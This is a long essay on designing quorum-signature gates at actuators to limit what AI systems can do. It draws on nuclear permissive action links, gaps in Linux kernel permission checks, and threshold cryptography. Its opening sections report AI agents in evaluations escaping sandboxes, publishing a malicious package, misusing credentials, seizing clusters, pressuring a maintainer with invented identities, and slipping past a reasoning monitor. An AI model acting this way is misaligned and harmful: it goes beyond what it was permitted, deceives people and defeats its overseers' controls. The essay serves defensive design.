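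In one incident, a model published a malicious package in Python's public package registry. The package ran on 15 outside systems before the registry's security systems removed it about an hour later. One of the 15 belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. The model used credentials from that company to get further into its infrastructure, although it had no information that the company existed when it published the package. A designer listing the model's channels beforehand could have included publishing software but could not have named the 15 systems that the package would reach.

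Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who read 100 runs at random would have had less than a 0.5% chance of seeing any of the six. In a later assessment, Anthropic said that even its full review had missed a set of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The same partner had built the environments in all four incidents.

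The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a different case on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts it with the earlier incidents because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, which they needed to download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff did not anticipate that agents would use the connection to target people. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. An agent also publicly offered to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

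AISI found no real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided through human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. Schneier (2026) read the instructions AISI had given the agents and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. If instructions don't mention other people, an agent can still use people as a channel without breaking the rules.

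None of these sandboxes contained a quorum gate. The testers had also switched off safeguards and given the models hacking tasks, so we cannot infer from these incidents how often a gate on an ordinary service would fail. But a gate placed near an AI system, like any boundary around one, depends on knowing the system's exits, and expert teams at three organisations got them wrong. OpenAI knew about the package service but not everything it could do. Anthropic did not know that a connection existed. AISI knew about its connection but misjudged how agents would use it.

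The agents' reason for looking for other routes also applies to the network-defence service. Agents looked mostly when the intended route failed. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's evaluation, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The service is in a similar position whenever it proposes a large cut and three officials do not approve it.

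### Missing checks in the Linux kernel

The kernel of the Linux operating system is a useful comparison because anyone can read all of its source code, so poor records or hidden settings are less likely to explain such oversights there. It contains hundreds of permission checks, which act as small gates. Before a function does something privileged, such as reconfiguring the network, the code should check that the caller has the right to do it. A path that reaches the function without this check is a bypass.

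*PeX* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that examines the possible paths to each privileged function. The tool found 36 new errors in version 4.18.5 of the kernel, and the kernel's developers confirmed 14. Some of the errors were inconsistent or redundant checks, not all of which leave a path open. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021) searched the same version with a tool that also runs the kernel to test whether suspicious paths work. They counted 22 flaws, 19 from missing checks and 3 from misused ones. By their count, PeX had caught only 14 of the 22, among 2,088 warnings. Seven of the 22 were new, and the developers had confirmed two of those by publication.

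Hu and colleagues identified 3,423 privileged functions, and a sample suggested that 83% of these, or about 2,840, really were privileged. Twenty-two flaws among them gives a rough error rate of 0.8%. The true rate could be higher, because the tool cannot detect a privileged function that no check ever protects, or lower, because the developers may not accept all the new findings.

*Detecting Missing-Check Bugs via Semantic- and Context-Aware Criticalness and Constraints Inferences* (Lu, Pakki and Wu, 2019) reports a lower figure from a search for missing security checks of every kind, not only permission checks. The search found 278 new bugs in a kernel with more than 400,000 checks, or about 0.07%, and the maintainers accepted fixes for 151 of them.

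Such faults can also last for years. *KNighter* (2025), which used a language model to write bug-finding programs, found 92 previously unknown kernel bugs of all types, which had been in the code for an average of 4.3 years.

### Fifty channels

Suppose that the network-defence service has 50 channels that could lead to a lost connection, and that its designers overlook each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one stays open is

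1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰.

The total chance is 39.5% if p is 1% and 4.9% if p is 0.1%. The two rates from the Linux kernel, 0.8% and 0.07%, are close to these values of p, although a kernel function is only loosely comparable to an effect channel. To bring the total chance below 1%, the designers would have to overlook no more than about one channel in 5,000.

If the service gains one connection a week, it has 102 channels after a year, and at p = 1% the chance that at least one is open is 64%.

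Independence is the weakest assumption here, because oversights tend to cluster. One partner had built every environment in Anthropic's four incidents, and OpenAI's agents got out through the same package service before and after its rebuild. With 50 channels and p = 1%, the chance that at least one is open ranges from 1%, if the channels are always all open or all closed, to 50%, if no two are ever open together. Clustering therefore makes failures rarer than the formula suggests. The average number of open channels stays at 0.5, so these rarer failures involve more open channels, up to all 50.

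A second reviewer also helps less if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Two people who each miss 1% of channels would together miss only 0.01% if their mistakes were independent, and the chance of an open channel would fall to about 0.5%. But if both work from the same network diagram, they will both miss whatever is not on it. The chance of missing a kind of channel that nobody has thought of is 100%, and one such channel makes the rest of the calculation irrelevant.

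### What the usual remedies achieve

The most basic remedy is fail-safe defaults, which block every channel that is not on a list. This would have stopped the Anthropic incidents if the network had enforced the list, rather than the partner merely assuming that it did. It would not have stopped the others, because OpenAI permitted the package service and AISI permitted the internet connection. An entry such as "package service" is too coarse. "Fetch these approved packages, and write nothing" specifies much more precisely what can get out, and the operators then have to make sure that the service can do nothing else. OpenAI now bars its high-risk workloads from indirect as well as direct internet access. AISI requires staff to justify internet access each time.

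Removing standing credentials closes channels that an AI system could use without further ingenuity, such as the service's old maintenance credential. It also leaves less authority for deputies to misuse. But this has limits. OpenAI's responders withdrew the agents' shared credential on 5 and 6 July, and the agents were out again on 8 July. At Hugging Face, the agents began with credentials that users had exposed on the public internet, and OpenAI had no power to remove those.

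Lampson suggested limiting the capacity of covert channels as an easier alternative to closing them. A cap on outgoing data works well against the theft of something large, such as a database, but does little to stop commands, since an order to disconnect a hospital fits in a few dozen bytes. Limits on the number of actions are more useful for a gate. An operator's queue that accepts five tickets an hour from the service cannot carry thirty thousand disconnections unless one ticket can cover many. Monitoring volume can also reveal unknown channels. AISI discovered its incident through unusual data transfers, and OpenAI's responders found the takeover of the package service because the agents had overloaded it.

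Continuous testing helps because a list of channels goes out of date. A test that tried to reach the internet from inside the sandbox would probably have exposed Anthropic's open connection, and Anthropic names validation of all internet paths as a missed safeguard. If testing finds nine out of ten overlooked channels, it reduces p from 1% to 0.1% and the chance of an open channel to 4.9%. This works only if the testers look where the designers did not. OpenAI plans to use its own models to attack its defences continuously, which at least gives the tester abilities similar to those of the system it is testing.

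A failed attack is weak evidence that no path exists, as the three failed attempts on 6 July showed. Repairs need testing too. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) found that incomplete security fixes in the Linux kernel had an incubation period of two to seven months. Monitoring an AI system's written reasoning can help, but it can also miss incidents. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this type on its own incidents, they missed the incident involving the malicious package, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

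Putting the gate at the actuator avoids most of the listing, because the switch has far fewer ways in than the service has ways out. If a switch has three ways in and the designers have a 1% chance of overlooking each, the chance that at least one is open is about 3%. A country with 40 providers has 120 ways in, so the chance that at least one provider has a bypass is about 70%. The service could then cut off only the customers of providers with a bypass. But if all 40 providers buy the same model of switch, one oversight may open every switch. Using varied equipment limits this damage, though it also makes the gates expensive to install.

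A quorum gate at the actuator requires somebody to name the effect beforehand and to control the device that produces it. Nobody could have fitted one to the 15 systems that ran the malicious package, or to the judgement of a volunteer who maintains public software. For effects like these, only the measures closer to the AI system are available. An actuator's own defences can also fail. Hugging Face was the agents' target, not their sandbox, and they found flaws in its production systems and took control of several clusters. A gate at the actuator therefore has to work even when the attacker controls the machines around it.

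## Permissive action links: a lock built into the weapon

American weapon engineers faced a similar problem around 1960. Allied aircraft and missiles in Europe carried nuclear weapons that only the US president was supposed to release, and anyone who seized a weapon might also control the aircraft, the storage site and the guards. The engineers therefore put a coded lock, called a permissive action link, inside the weapon. Much about these locks is secret, but the open literature covers the principles and a good deal of the history.

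### The inspection of 1960

In February 1961 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) reported to President Kennedy on a tour of more than fifteen nuclear weapon installations in eight countries, from the United Kingdom to Turkey. American soldiers officially kept custody of the weapons, but the committee called this system "fictional" and warned of unauthorised use.

Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went on the tour. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) recounts that at one airbase he saw German fighter-bombers loaded with American bombs that the German pilots virtually controlled. Agnew asked the young American on guard what he would do if the pilots ran out to take off without permission. The sentry was not sure, and Agnew told him to "shoot at those things and don't worry about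 it", meaning the bombs. The sentry was a gate in the right place, close to the actuator, but he was one person with a rifle and no clear instructions.

Agnew already knew of a device that could do better. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, traces it to a safety problem. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most of the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, were fitting warheads with sensors that kept them inert until they felt the forces of a real flight. Demolition charges never fly, so these sensors would have had nothing to detect. A Sandia engineer invented a switch that closed only when it received a particular series of pulses from outside. Agnew realised that if only certain people knew the series, the same switch would keep everyone else from using the weapon.

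In a January 1961 memo, Agnew described a small coded receiver that would sit in a relatively inaccessible part of the weapon, with a cable running to a connector that the crew could reach. The receiver would interrupt circuits needed to arm the weapon and complete them only when it received the right signal. The owner could change the code.

Three high-level committees studied the question that year, and some concluded that guards and fences were enough. The armed services also objected to the device's first name, "prescribed action link", and had "prescribed" changed to "permissive". Stevens connects the change to the dispute between civilians and the military over who controlled the weapons.

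### What Kennedy ordered

Kennedy signed the order on 6 June 1962. It is the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), and it covers all nuclear weapons dispersed to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. Attached is a memo by Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, which lists four things such a lock might achieve, in rising order of technical difficulty:

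1. stop a single mentally disturbed person;
2. satisfy the legal and political requirement of American control;
3. prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or a battle;
4. make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that has seized it.

Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably be decisive against a disturbed individual and would deter unauthorised use by the forces holding the weapons. The fourth aim could not be met until somebody developed a weapon that would destroy itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock. A foreign power that has captured a weapon can work on it for as long as it likes, unlike a soldier on a guarded base, who has only minutes alone with it.

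The memo also notes that officers at any level of command could hold the code. If the American officer beside the weapon held it, the weapon would be as ready for use as before, and no better controlled. The same lock could therefore require the consent of a distant headquarters or only that of the officer beside the weapon, depending on who held the code.

### How the lock binds

The lock has to interrupt something the weapon cannot work without, so the designer looks for a circuit that every path to detonation passes through. It also matters how hard it is to add a new path. According to a 1987 article by the political scientist Dan Caldwell, the first permissive action links were attached to the weapon's electrical circuitry, and designers recognised that it would be relatively easy to "wire around" them. They responded by burying the lock so deep that an intruder would have to take the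 weapon apart to reach it. This makes a bypass slower and more difficult, but somebody with a workshop and a few weeks might still manage it.

The last step was to make the weapon disable itself. In newer designs, Caldwell wrote, a protective skin encloses the lock or the whole weapon, and penetrating it causes automatic and irreparable damage. Stein and Feaver date this approach to 1961, when scientists at the Livermore laboratory stopped trying to build an indestructible lock and set out to make interference ruin the weapon. By 1964 they had shown that this would work. If such a weapon detects tampering or receives too many false codes, it has to go back to the factory for reassembly.

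An intruder can still cut through the skin, but doing so destroys the part that a bypass would have to reach. The designer therefore doesn't have to foresee every way of rewiring the weapon, only to make sure that every way in triggers the damage. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) lists this active protection separately from the coded lock. It also lists command disablement, which lets the people guarding the weapon disable critical parts, for instance when a base is about to be captured.

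### The categories from A to F

The coded locks came in several generations. The table draws on *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005), a student paper that gathers the public record, and on its older sources, which disagree on some details. Elliott lists no category E.

| Lock | Length of code | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 digits, later 4 | Later models let two people hold half the code each |
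| Category A | 4 digits | An electromechanical switch, which the crew operated with a portable unit |
| Category B | Up to 6 digits | Crews could unlock it from the cockpit, relock it, check the code and change it; later models limited the number of tries |
| Category C | 6 digits | Too many wrong codes disabled the weapon (it may be only a later version of B) |
| Category D | 6 digits | Different codes for different groups of weapons, codes for training, and codes that disable the weapon |
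| Category F | 12 digits | Otherwise similar to D |

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. If a lock allows unlimited tries and each takes ten seconds, a person can enter them all in 28 hours. Category A's designers accepted this because they assumed the weapon would stay among people who would notice someone working at it for a day. Such a lock gives little protection once a weapon is stolen.

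A limit on tries does more than extra digits. With six digits and, say, five tries, an outsider who guesses at random has a chance of five in a million. But splitting the code weakens this protection against insiders. A person who legitimately holds three of the six digits has only 1,000 possibilities left for the rest, so five tries succeed with a probability of one in 200. With a twelve-digit code split in the same way, the chance falls back to five in a million. Long codes are therefore still useful when tries are limited, because they keep half a code from being most of a code. (Threshold keys avoid the problem, since a holder of too few shares learns nothing about the rest.)

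Rekeying locks out people who knew the old code but should no longer have access. Training codes let crews practise without handling the real code, because they produce a realistic response but unlock nothing.

### Strong links, weak links and the exclusion region

American weapons also have separate structural barriers against accidents such as fires, crashes and lightning strikes. Designers put the parts critical to detonation inside an *exclusion region*, which these barriers isolate from outside sources of energy. The barriers have only a few small openings, which allow the weapon to work when its owner wants it to.

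A *strong link* guards each opening. Eugene Kenderdine describes it as an electromechanical gate for energy with a built-in combination lock. It opens only for a *unique signal*, a pattern that ordinary equipment and accidents are very unlikely to produce. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *The unique signal concept for detonation safety in nuclear weapons*, the signal's purpose is to communicate intent unambiguously. Elliott describes a typical signal as a sequence of 24 events. If each event has two possible values, a random sequence has a one in 2²⁴ chance of matching, or about one in 17 million. After a single mistake, the link locks and accepts no further attempts.

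A hot enough fire would eventually destroy any barrier, so the designers add *weak links*. A weak link is a part that the weapon needs to detonate. The conditions that threaten the barrier permanently disable this part first, so the weapon no longer works by the time the barrier gives way.

Brewer, in *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, names the three principles behind this arrangement. *Isolation* separates the critical parts from energy that could operate them. *Incompatibility* means that they respond only to energy or information that nothing will duplicate by accident. *Inoperability* is the predictable inability to function. Brewer infers from these principles that if a weapon's energy sources respond safely in an accident, the analyst does not have to consider the paths that energy might take. The same reasoning is useful for networked services, where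 it is sometimes easier to remove what every channel depends on than to find all the channels.

Some of this carries over directly to software. The network-defence switch could accept a large cut only as a special type of message that no script or mistyped command would produce. This protects only against mistakes, since an AI system that can read the switch's manual can compose the message. The switch could also require a permit for large cuts that expires every few minutes unless the gate renews it. If the gate crashes, the permit lapses and the switch can no longer make large cuts, even if no one has noticed the fault.

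### Two links at one in a thousand

Brewer gives the official requirements. Before a weapon has received the signals that enable it, the chance of an unintended nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident.

Nobody can test a weapon in a million crashes. The physicist Sidney Drell explained in 1993 how designers reach the figure without doing so. Analysis and tests give confidence that a single strong link isolates the weapon to better than one part in a thousand across a very broad range of accidents. Two independent links therefore give

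0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

which is one in a million. One link opens on an operator's coded input and the other on evidence of an appropriate flight.

The multiplication is valid only if the failure of one link says nothing about the other. Suppose that each link fails with probability p = 0.001 in an accident, and that a share c of those failures has a cause that opens both links, such as a crash that crushes them together. The chance that both fail is then approximately

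cp + ((1 − c)p)².

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both links fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 9,900 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

Even if only one failure in a thousand is shared, the risk that both links fail is double what it would be if they were independent. Shared failures also limit the benefit of better links. If one failure in ten is shared (c = 0.1), making each link ten times more reliable reduces the combined risk only about tenfold, to about one in 100,000, whereas the risk with independent links would fall a hundredfold.

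Designers therefore try to make the links fail for different reasons. Sandia Lab News (2013) compares one missile warhead to a vault with two doors, one electrical and one magnetic, each of which opens to its own signal. Brewer recommends looking for differences in function, timing and physical properties, and warns that designers may be tempted to assert independence without enough technical evidence. An AI operator who puts two software gates in a row should take the same care, because a stolen administrator password opens both gates if they run on the same cloud account.

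People can also remove a link deliberately. Stevens describes a bomb with the new safety system that NATO aircraft carried on alert. The aircraft were too old to send the unique signal in flight, so the Air Force could either have it sent on the ground or use a bypass that the designers had provided. Stevens argued that the loading crew should send it as late as possible. The Air Force chose the bypass, and the bombs stood on alert with one of their two safety features disabled. On Drell's figures, this takes the assurance from one in a million back to one in a thousand. Sandia National Laboratories later collected many examples of ill-advised departures from the unique-signal method that can seriously degrade safety.

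### Why a safety link does not stop an intruder

The calculation for two strong links covers only accidents. An intruder skilled enough to defeat one link may be almost certain to defeat the other, so multiplying two small probabilities makes no sense in that case.

The unique signal shows the difference most clearly. It is usually unclassified. A fire cannot look it up, so publishing it costs nothing in safety, whereas a published unlocking code would be worthless. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of an expert panel that Drell chaired, accordingly treats the two matters separately. Safety means preventing unintended detonations and the release of radioactive material. *Control* means preventing unauthorised use. (*Security*, in this vocabulary, is the narrower matter of keeping unauthorised people away from the weapon.)

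Sandia kept the safety and control hardware separate and had different groups develop them. Stevens explains that both are normally open switches that block arming, but they should close at different times. The safety switch should close as late as possible, after an irrevocable commitment to the target. The control switch should close as soon as practicable after authorisation arrives, so that the weapon is ready. A single switch doing both jobs would sacrifice some safety by closing early or some readiness by closing late.

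The Department of Defense's 1996 chapter nevertheless calls use control and safety "inseparable", because engineers have to assess how a control feature affects safety. Elliott goes further and argues that the strong links also serve as controls, since they make it effectively impossible to use a weapon without the proper signals. That is probably true for a thief who knows nothing about the weapon, but the argument is much less convincing for an insider with the manuals.

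### The code that enables and the order that authorises

Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) distinguishes two messages. The *enabling* message contains the code that unlocks the weapon. The *authorising* message is the order to use it, given by the president or whoever lawfully acts in the president's place. The codes a US president carries are for the authorising message. They prove the president's identity and don't unlock anything.

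A crew can have the code without an order, which leaves it able to use the weapon but forbidden to. It can also have an order without the code, and Wiesner accepted in his memo that weapons would be inoperable if the code never arrived. The military therefore had to decide how widely to distribute the codes. Donald Cotter, a former Sandia engineer and Pentagon official, wrote in 1987 that distributing them too widely could compromise control, while holding them in too few places might mean losing them to an enemy attack.

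The weapon checks only the code, so people have to check the order. Under the NATO procedure in the 1996 chapter, the American unit that guards a weapon hands it to an allied unit only after a valid order has arrived through both the NATO and the American chains of command. In the Minuteman missile force, according to Elliott, a second crew elsewhere has to confirm a two-key launch, or the launch is delayed for hours. Such checks can fail even if nobody tampers with a lock. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer whom Burr cites, said that two crew members could have composed a complete and valid launch order for the entire strategic missile force.

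A weapon can also be unlocked long before it is used. B-1 bomber crews cannot operate the locks from the cockpit, so when the aircraft is on alert, its weapons are unlocked before take-off. After that, the permissive action link no longer restricts anyone, but the crew still needs a different code for a separate switch that controls release.

A designer of gates for AI systems can easily reproduce the weak form of this arrangement. Suppose that, once three officials have approved a cut, the gate sends the network-defence service a password that the switch accepts. The vote authorises the cut but the password enables it, so the service can keep the password and make the next cut without a vote. Nuclear forces can tolerate this separation between authorising and enabling because the people who handle the code are supposed to demand an order before they use the weapon. An automated service has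 nobody to make that demand, which is one more reason for the switch to check the signatures itself.

### Twenty years of slow adoption

Wiesner estimated in his memo that the programme Kennedy chose would be complete by August 1964. Stevens puts the extra funding at $23 million. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work the highest national priority in March.

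Thomas Reed, a former Secretary of the Air Force, wrote in *At the Abyss* (2004) that the Secretary of Defense learned in 1974, during an armed quarrel between two NATO members, that many tactical weapons had no permissive action links and that some of those countries' commanders wanted the weapons. Reed dates complete deployment of the links to 1976, but according to Stein and Feaver, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks in 1981. Both accounts can be right only if Reed counted those older locks as permissive action links.

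Forces outside the NATO programme took longer to adopt such controls. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on those missiles until a feasibility report was ready, and Burr quotes Blair as saying that the missiles had no locking codes until 1977. The well-known report that the codes were all zeros concerns the same missiles. Submarines at sea relied mainly on procedures that require much of the crew to take part, partly because sending messages to submarines is hard.

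The delay was partly due to resistance from the services, which wanted weapons that would always work when ordered. The early equipment gave them some reason for concern. Stevens reports that control electronics and battery chargers in Europe developed reliability problems, and that the Sandia engineers who went to fix them met extreme resentment. The military eventually accepted the locks because locked weapons could go to more places. Dispersed weapons were harder for an enemy to destroy, and the locks made dispersal acceptable. Elliott finds it ironic that a control measure encouraged wider deployment. Quorum gates could have the same effect on AI systems, since an organisation that trusts its gate will delegate more to the system behind it. If the gate has a bypass, the organisation is then worse off than it would have been without a gate.

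Old hardware was another obstacle. Many early weapons had no strong links and too little room in the firing system to add them, according to a summary of *The history of nuclear weapon safety devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998). In 1990 the House panel found that many older weapons still fell short of the safety criteria of the time, because improvement programmes had given priority to producing new ones. Wiesner had foreseen this difficulty with locks, and the 1962 memo recommended building an electronic lock into all future weapons so that the option of using it would always exist. The equivalent for a network switch is to include the signature check in its first version, even if nobody plans to turn it on yet.

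### How strong the binding is

Stein and Feaver report a belief that the newest locks of the 1980s would stop someone from detonating a weapon without the code, even if that person had the weapon, a set of drawings and the technical ability of a national laboratory. If that was true, the locks had met Wiesner's fourth aim. The Department of Defense is more cautious in its 1996 chapter. It says that coded devices "delay" deliberate unauthorised acts, and elsewhere that use control measures "prevent or delay" them.

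No public test can settle which description is more accurate. The designs are secret, and the open claims come mostly from people with ties to the programme or from scholars who relied on them. The absence of any known unauthorised detonation is also weak evidence of how strong the locks are, because guards, fences and the loyalty of crews may have prevented anyone from seriously attacking them.

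Stevens recounts that Sandia sent an early prototype to a National Security Agency facility, where specialists tried for about two weeks to pick the code and failed. John Kane, an engineer in the same division as the lock's inventor, was not satisfied and found a way to pick it. Stevens infers that an attacker's deep knowledge of the technology may matter more than independence from the designer. Sandia also hired two outside organisations in 1963 because its own staff were so specialised. It would be sensible to have both insiders and outsiders test an AI gate, since insiders know where the design is weak and outsiders don't share the designers' assumptions.

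Sandia's testers also had no specification to test against, because nobody had defined the threats the locks were supposed to withstand or how the locks should respond. The House panel later recommended permanent "red teams" to challenge the design and handling of every weapon. These teams would have direct access to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy when they could not settle a safety dispute with the designers. The panel was concerned that people had known about serious problems for at least a decade without addressing them.

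### What carries over to AI systems

This kind of lock works for nuclear weapons for several reasons. A thief can't easily get the same effect from something else. The weapon is a single object that its makers can seal, and it doesn't need software updates over a network. Its owner would also rather lose it than let the wrong person use it, so it can be designed to destroy itself when the user's authorization is uncertain.

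Some actuators that an AI system might command are similar. One example is a valve that releases a toxic gas and can stay shut indefinitely without harm. Its maker can put the signature check inside the sealed valve housing, in front of the only motor that can open the valve, and design the valve to jam shut if someone opens the housing. Even an AI system that controls every computer in the plant then cannot open the valve. The key that a company uses to sign its software releases is another good candidate. If the key exists only in a hardware security module that erases it when tampered with, no other device can produce the signature. In both cases the designer has to check whether there is another way to produce the same effect, such as a second valve on the same tank or an older signing key that customers' machines still accept.

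The network-defence switch lacks most of these properties. Customers can also lose their connections through the billing program, a power cut or a faulty update, and sealing the switch would prevent none of these. The switch also needs new software several times a year. A program is even harder to protect in this way, because it has no skin around it and anyone who copies it to another machine can change the copy.

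A nuclear weapon is safe when it does nothing, but a network switch that shuts down when it detects tampering disconnects everyone who depends on it. An attacker who wants to cut off a hospital would only have to trigger the tamper response. A limit on failed attempts creates a similar weakness, because an AI system could submit five bad approvals and lock the officials out during a real infection. When the switch detects tampering, it should keep carrying traffic and disable only its ability to make large cuts. It should also count failed attempts separately for each sender. Even then, an attacker who has spread an infection can trigger the tamper response to stop the officials from containing it.

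## Threshold keys checked at the actuator

A weapon's coded lock opens for anyone who has the code, and anyone who has used the code once can use it again. A network switch can check a digital signature instead. The signer uses a private key to compute a number from the exact text of an order. Anyone with the matching public key can check that number but cannot produce it. A *threshold signature* divides the private key among n people so that any k of them can sign together. If five officials hold shares and any three can sign, two of them cannot compute the signature that the switch requires, even if a vote-counting program reports that three approved.

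### Splitting a number into shares

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them can open. This takes 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir used a curve instead of locks. Three points determine a parabola, so the secret can be the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each official can hold one other point on it.

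The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number, which keeps every value in a fixed range. Take the prime 17 and the secret 13, and pick the other two coefficients at random, here 10 and 2:

f(x) = 13 + 10x + 2x² (mod 17).

For official 1 this gives 13 + 10 + 2 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8. The five shares are (1, 8), (2, 7), (3, 10), (4, 0) and (5, 11).

To recover the secret, three officials multiply their shares by weights that depend only on which officials take part. For officials 1, 2 and 3 the weights are 3, −3 and 1:

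3×8 − 3×7 + 1×10 = 13.

For officials 1, 3 and 5, the weights are 4, 3 and 11, and the sum is 183, which again leaves a remainder of 13.

Two shares reveal nothing about the secret. A thief who has stolen the 8 and the 7 can work out that 3×8 − 3×7 = 3, so the secret is 3 plus the third official's share. But that share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 16, so the secret is too.

Officials can also renew their shares without changing the secret, by choosing a new parabola that crosses the axis at the same height. With 13 + 4x + 9x², official 3's share becomes 4. If the thief steals it and combines it with the old shares 8 and 7, the result is 7 instead of 13. Regular renewal therefore stops a thief who collects shares slowly. It doesn't shut out officials who have left, because any three people who kept their old shares can still recover 13. To shut them out, the remaining officials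 need a new key, and every switch needs the new public key.

Shamir also suggested giving a company's president three shares, so that the president could sign cheques alone. This is convenient, but the threshold is then a number of shares rather than people, so anyone who stole the president's shares could satisfy "three of n" alone.

### Why nobody should rebuild the key

In Shamir's example, three executives insert magnetic cards into a cheque-signing machine, which rebuilds the company's key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Shamir wrote that the machine needs no protection against inspection because it stores no secret.

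That is true of an idle machine, but somebody who can change its program can make it keep the key the next time three executives use it, and can then sign anything without them. If the officials rebuilt their key on a server that the network-defence service could alter, one approved cut might let the service make any number of cuts. The reusable password in the weapons comparison had the same defect.

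A hardware security module, such as the one that takes 3 of 7 smart cards in the internet's naming system, reduces this danger by making the key hard to copy, but the quorum then depends on one device's program counting correctly. If the cards only activate the device, it may sign whatever the attached computer sends, and the people in the room have to check each message. For a gate, the device should instead require three new approvals for every order.

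### Signing with the key in pieces

The officials can sign with their separate shares, without rebuilding the key or relying on a single device. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024; RFC 9591) specifies a way to do this. It represents the consensus of an internet research group and is not an internet standard.

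The public part of the calculation for the example above uses powers of 64, keeping only the remainder after division by 103. These remainders repeat every 17 steps, which matches the prime used for the shares. The public key is 76, the remainder for 64¹³. With numbers this small, anyone can work back from 76 to 13 by trying every exponent. Real keys use a prime of about 76 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from them with ordinary computers.

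In the first round, officials 1, 2 and 3 each pick a random number for this signature only, say 4, 9 and 2. Each publishes 64 raised to their number. The product of the three published values leaves a remainder of 30.

In the second round, a hash function turns the 30, the public key and the text of the order into another number, the *challenge*. Suppose it is 5. Each official computes

partial signature = one-time number + challenge × weight × share (mod 17).

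| Official | Share | Weight | One-time number | Partial signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | −3 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The partial signatures add up to 12, so the signature is the pair (30, 12). The switch checks whether 64¹² equals 30 × 76⁵, and both sides leave a remainder of 72. Nobody computed the whole key, 13, but a single person who held it and used the one-time number 15 would also have got 12, since 15 + 5×13 = 80.

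FROST itself has each official pick two one-time numbers and mixes them using a factor that depends on the order and on everyone's first-round values. This blocks forgeries that were possible against earlier schemes. Officials' devices must delete the one-time numbers after use. If official 1 reused the one-time number 4 with a challenge of 6, the partial signature would be 12. Anyone who saw both partial signatures could subtract the earlier one, 5, to get 7, which is the remainder of 3×8, and then work out the share.

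A coordinator passes messages between the officials and adds up the partial signatures. It holds no secrets, and the security argument holds even if an attacker controls it and up to k − 1 of the signers. Even the network-defence service could act as coordinator without being able to forge an order, though it could delay orders. A chosen signer can also block a signature by staying silent or sending a wrong value. The coordinator can tell who sent a wrong value and try again with somebody else.

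The protocol assumes that the officials already hold their shares, but how they get them is a weak point. If one computer creates the key and hands out the shares, a copy of the whole key left on that computer can be used to bypass the quorum. *Distributed key generation* avoids this by having the officials' devices create the shares jointly, so the whole key never exists anywhere.

More simply, the switch can store five public keys and require valid signatures from any three. It then has to maintain the list and count signatures correctly, but the record shows who signed, and removing an official means deleting one key. With FROST, the switch stores one key and checks one ordinary signature, which doesn't show which three officials made it. One version of FROST produces signatures in the widely used Ed25519 format, so a switch that already checks those needs no new cryptographic code.

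A large quantum computer would also break FROST, which matters for equipment that may stay in service for twenty years. Separate signatures can use a scheme designed to resist quantum attacks, such as ML-DSA, which *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) lists as a standardised option.

### One order from request to record

Suppose that the network-defence service finds an infection on 4,200 machines and asks to disconnect them.

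1. The service writes an order in a fixed format. The order names the switch, the action and every machine, and gives an order number, an expiry time and the version of the rules in force.
2. Each official's signing device receives the whole order and computes its *digest*, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters a single address.
3. Three officials approve. Their devices exchange first-round values and then compute partial signatures on the digest.
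4. The coordinator adds the partial signatures together and sends the order and the finished signature to the switch.
5. The switch's controller computes the digest again, from the order it is about to carry out, and checks the signature against its stored public key. It also compares the switch's name, the order number, the expiry time and the rules version with its own stored values.
6. The controller writes the order number to permanent memory and then drops the 4,200 lines.
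7. The controller saves the order, the signature, the time and the result. The coordinator saves the partial signatures, which show who signed.

The officials' devices have to compute the digest themselves. If the devices accepted a digest from the service, the officials could see one list and sign another. The format must also turn the same order into the same bytes every time, or a legitimate signature would fail at the switch. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check each message rather than sign whatever arrives. The digest ties the approval to the list, but it doesn't ensure that the officials understood the list.

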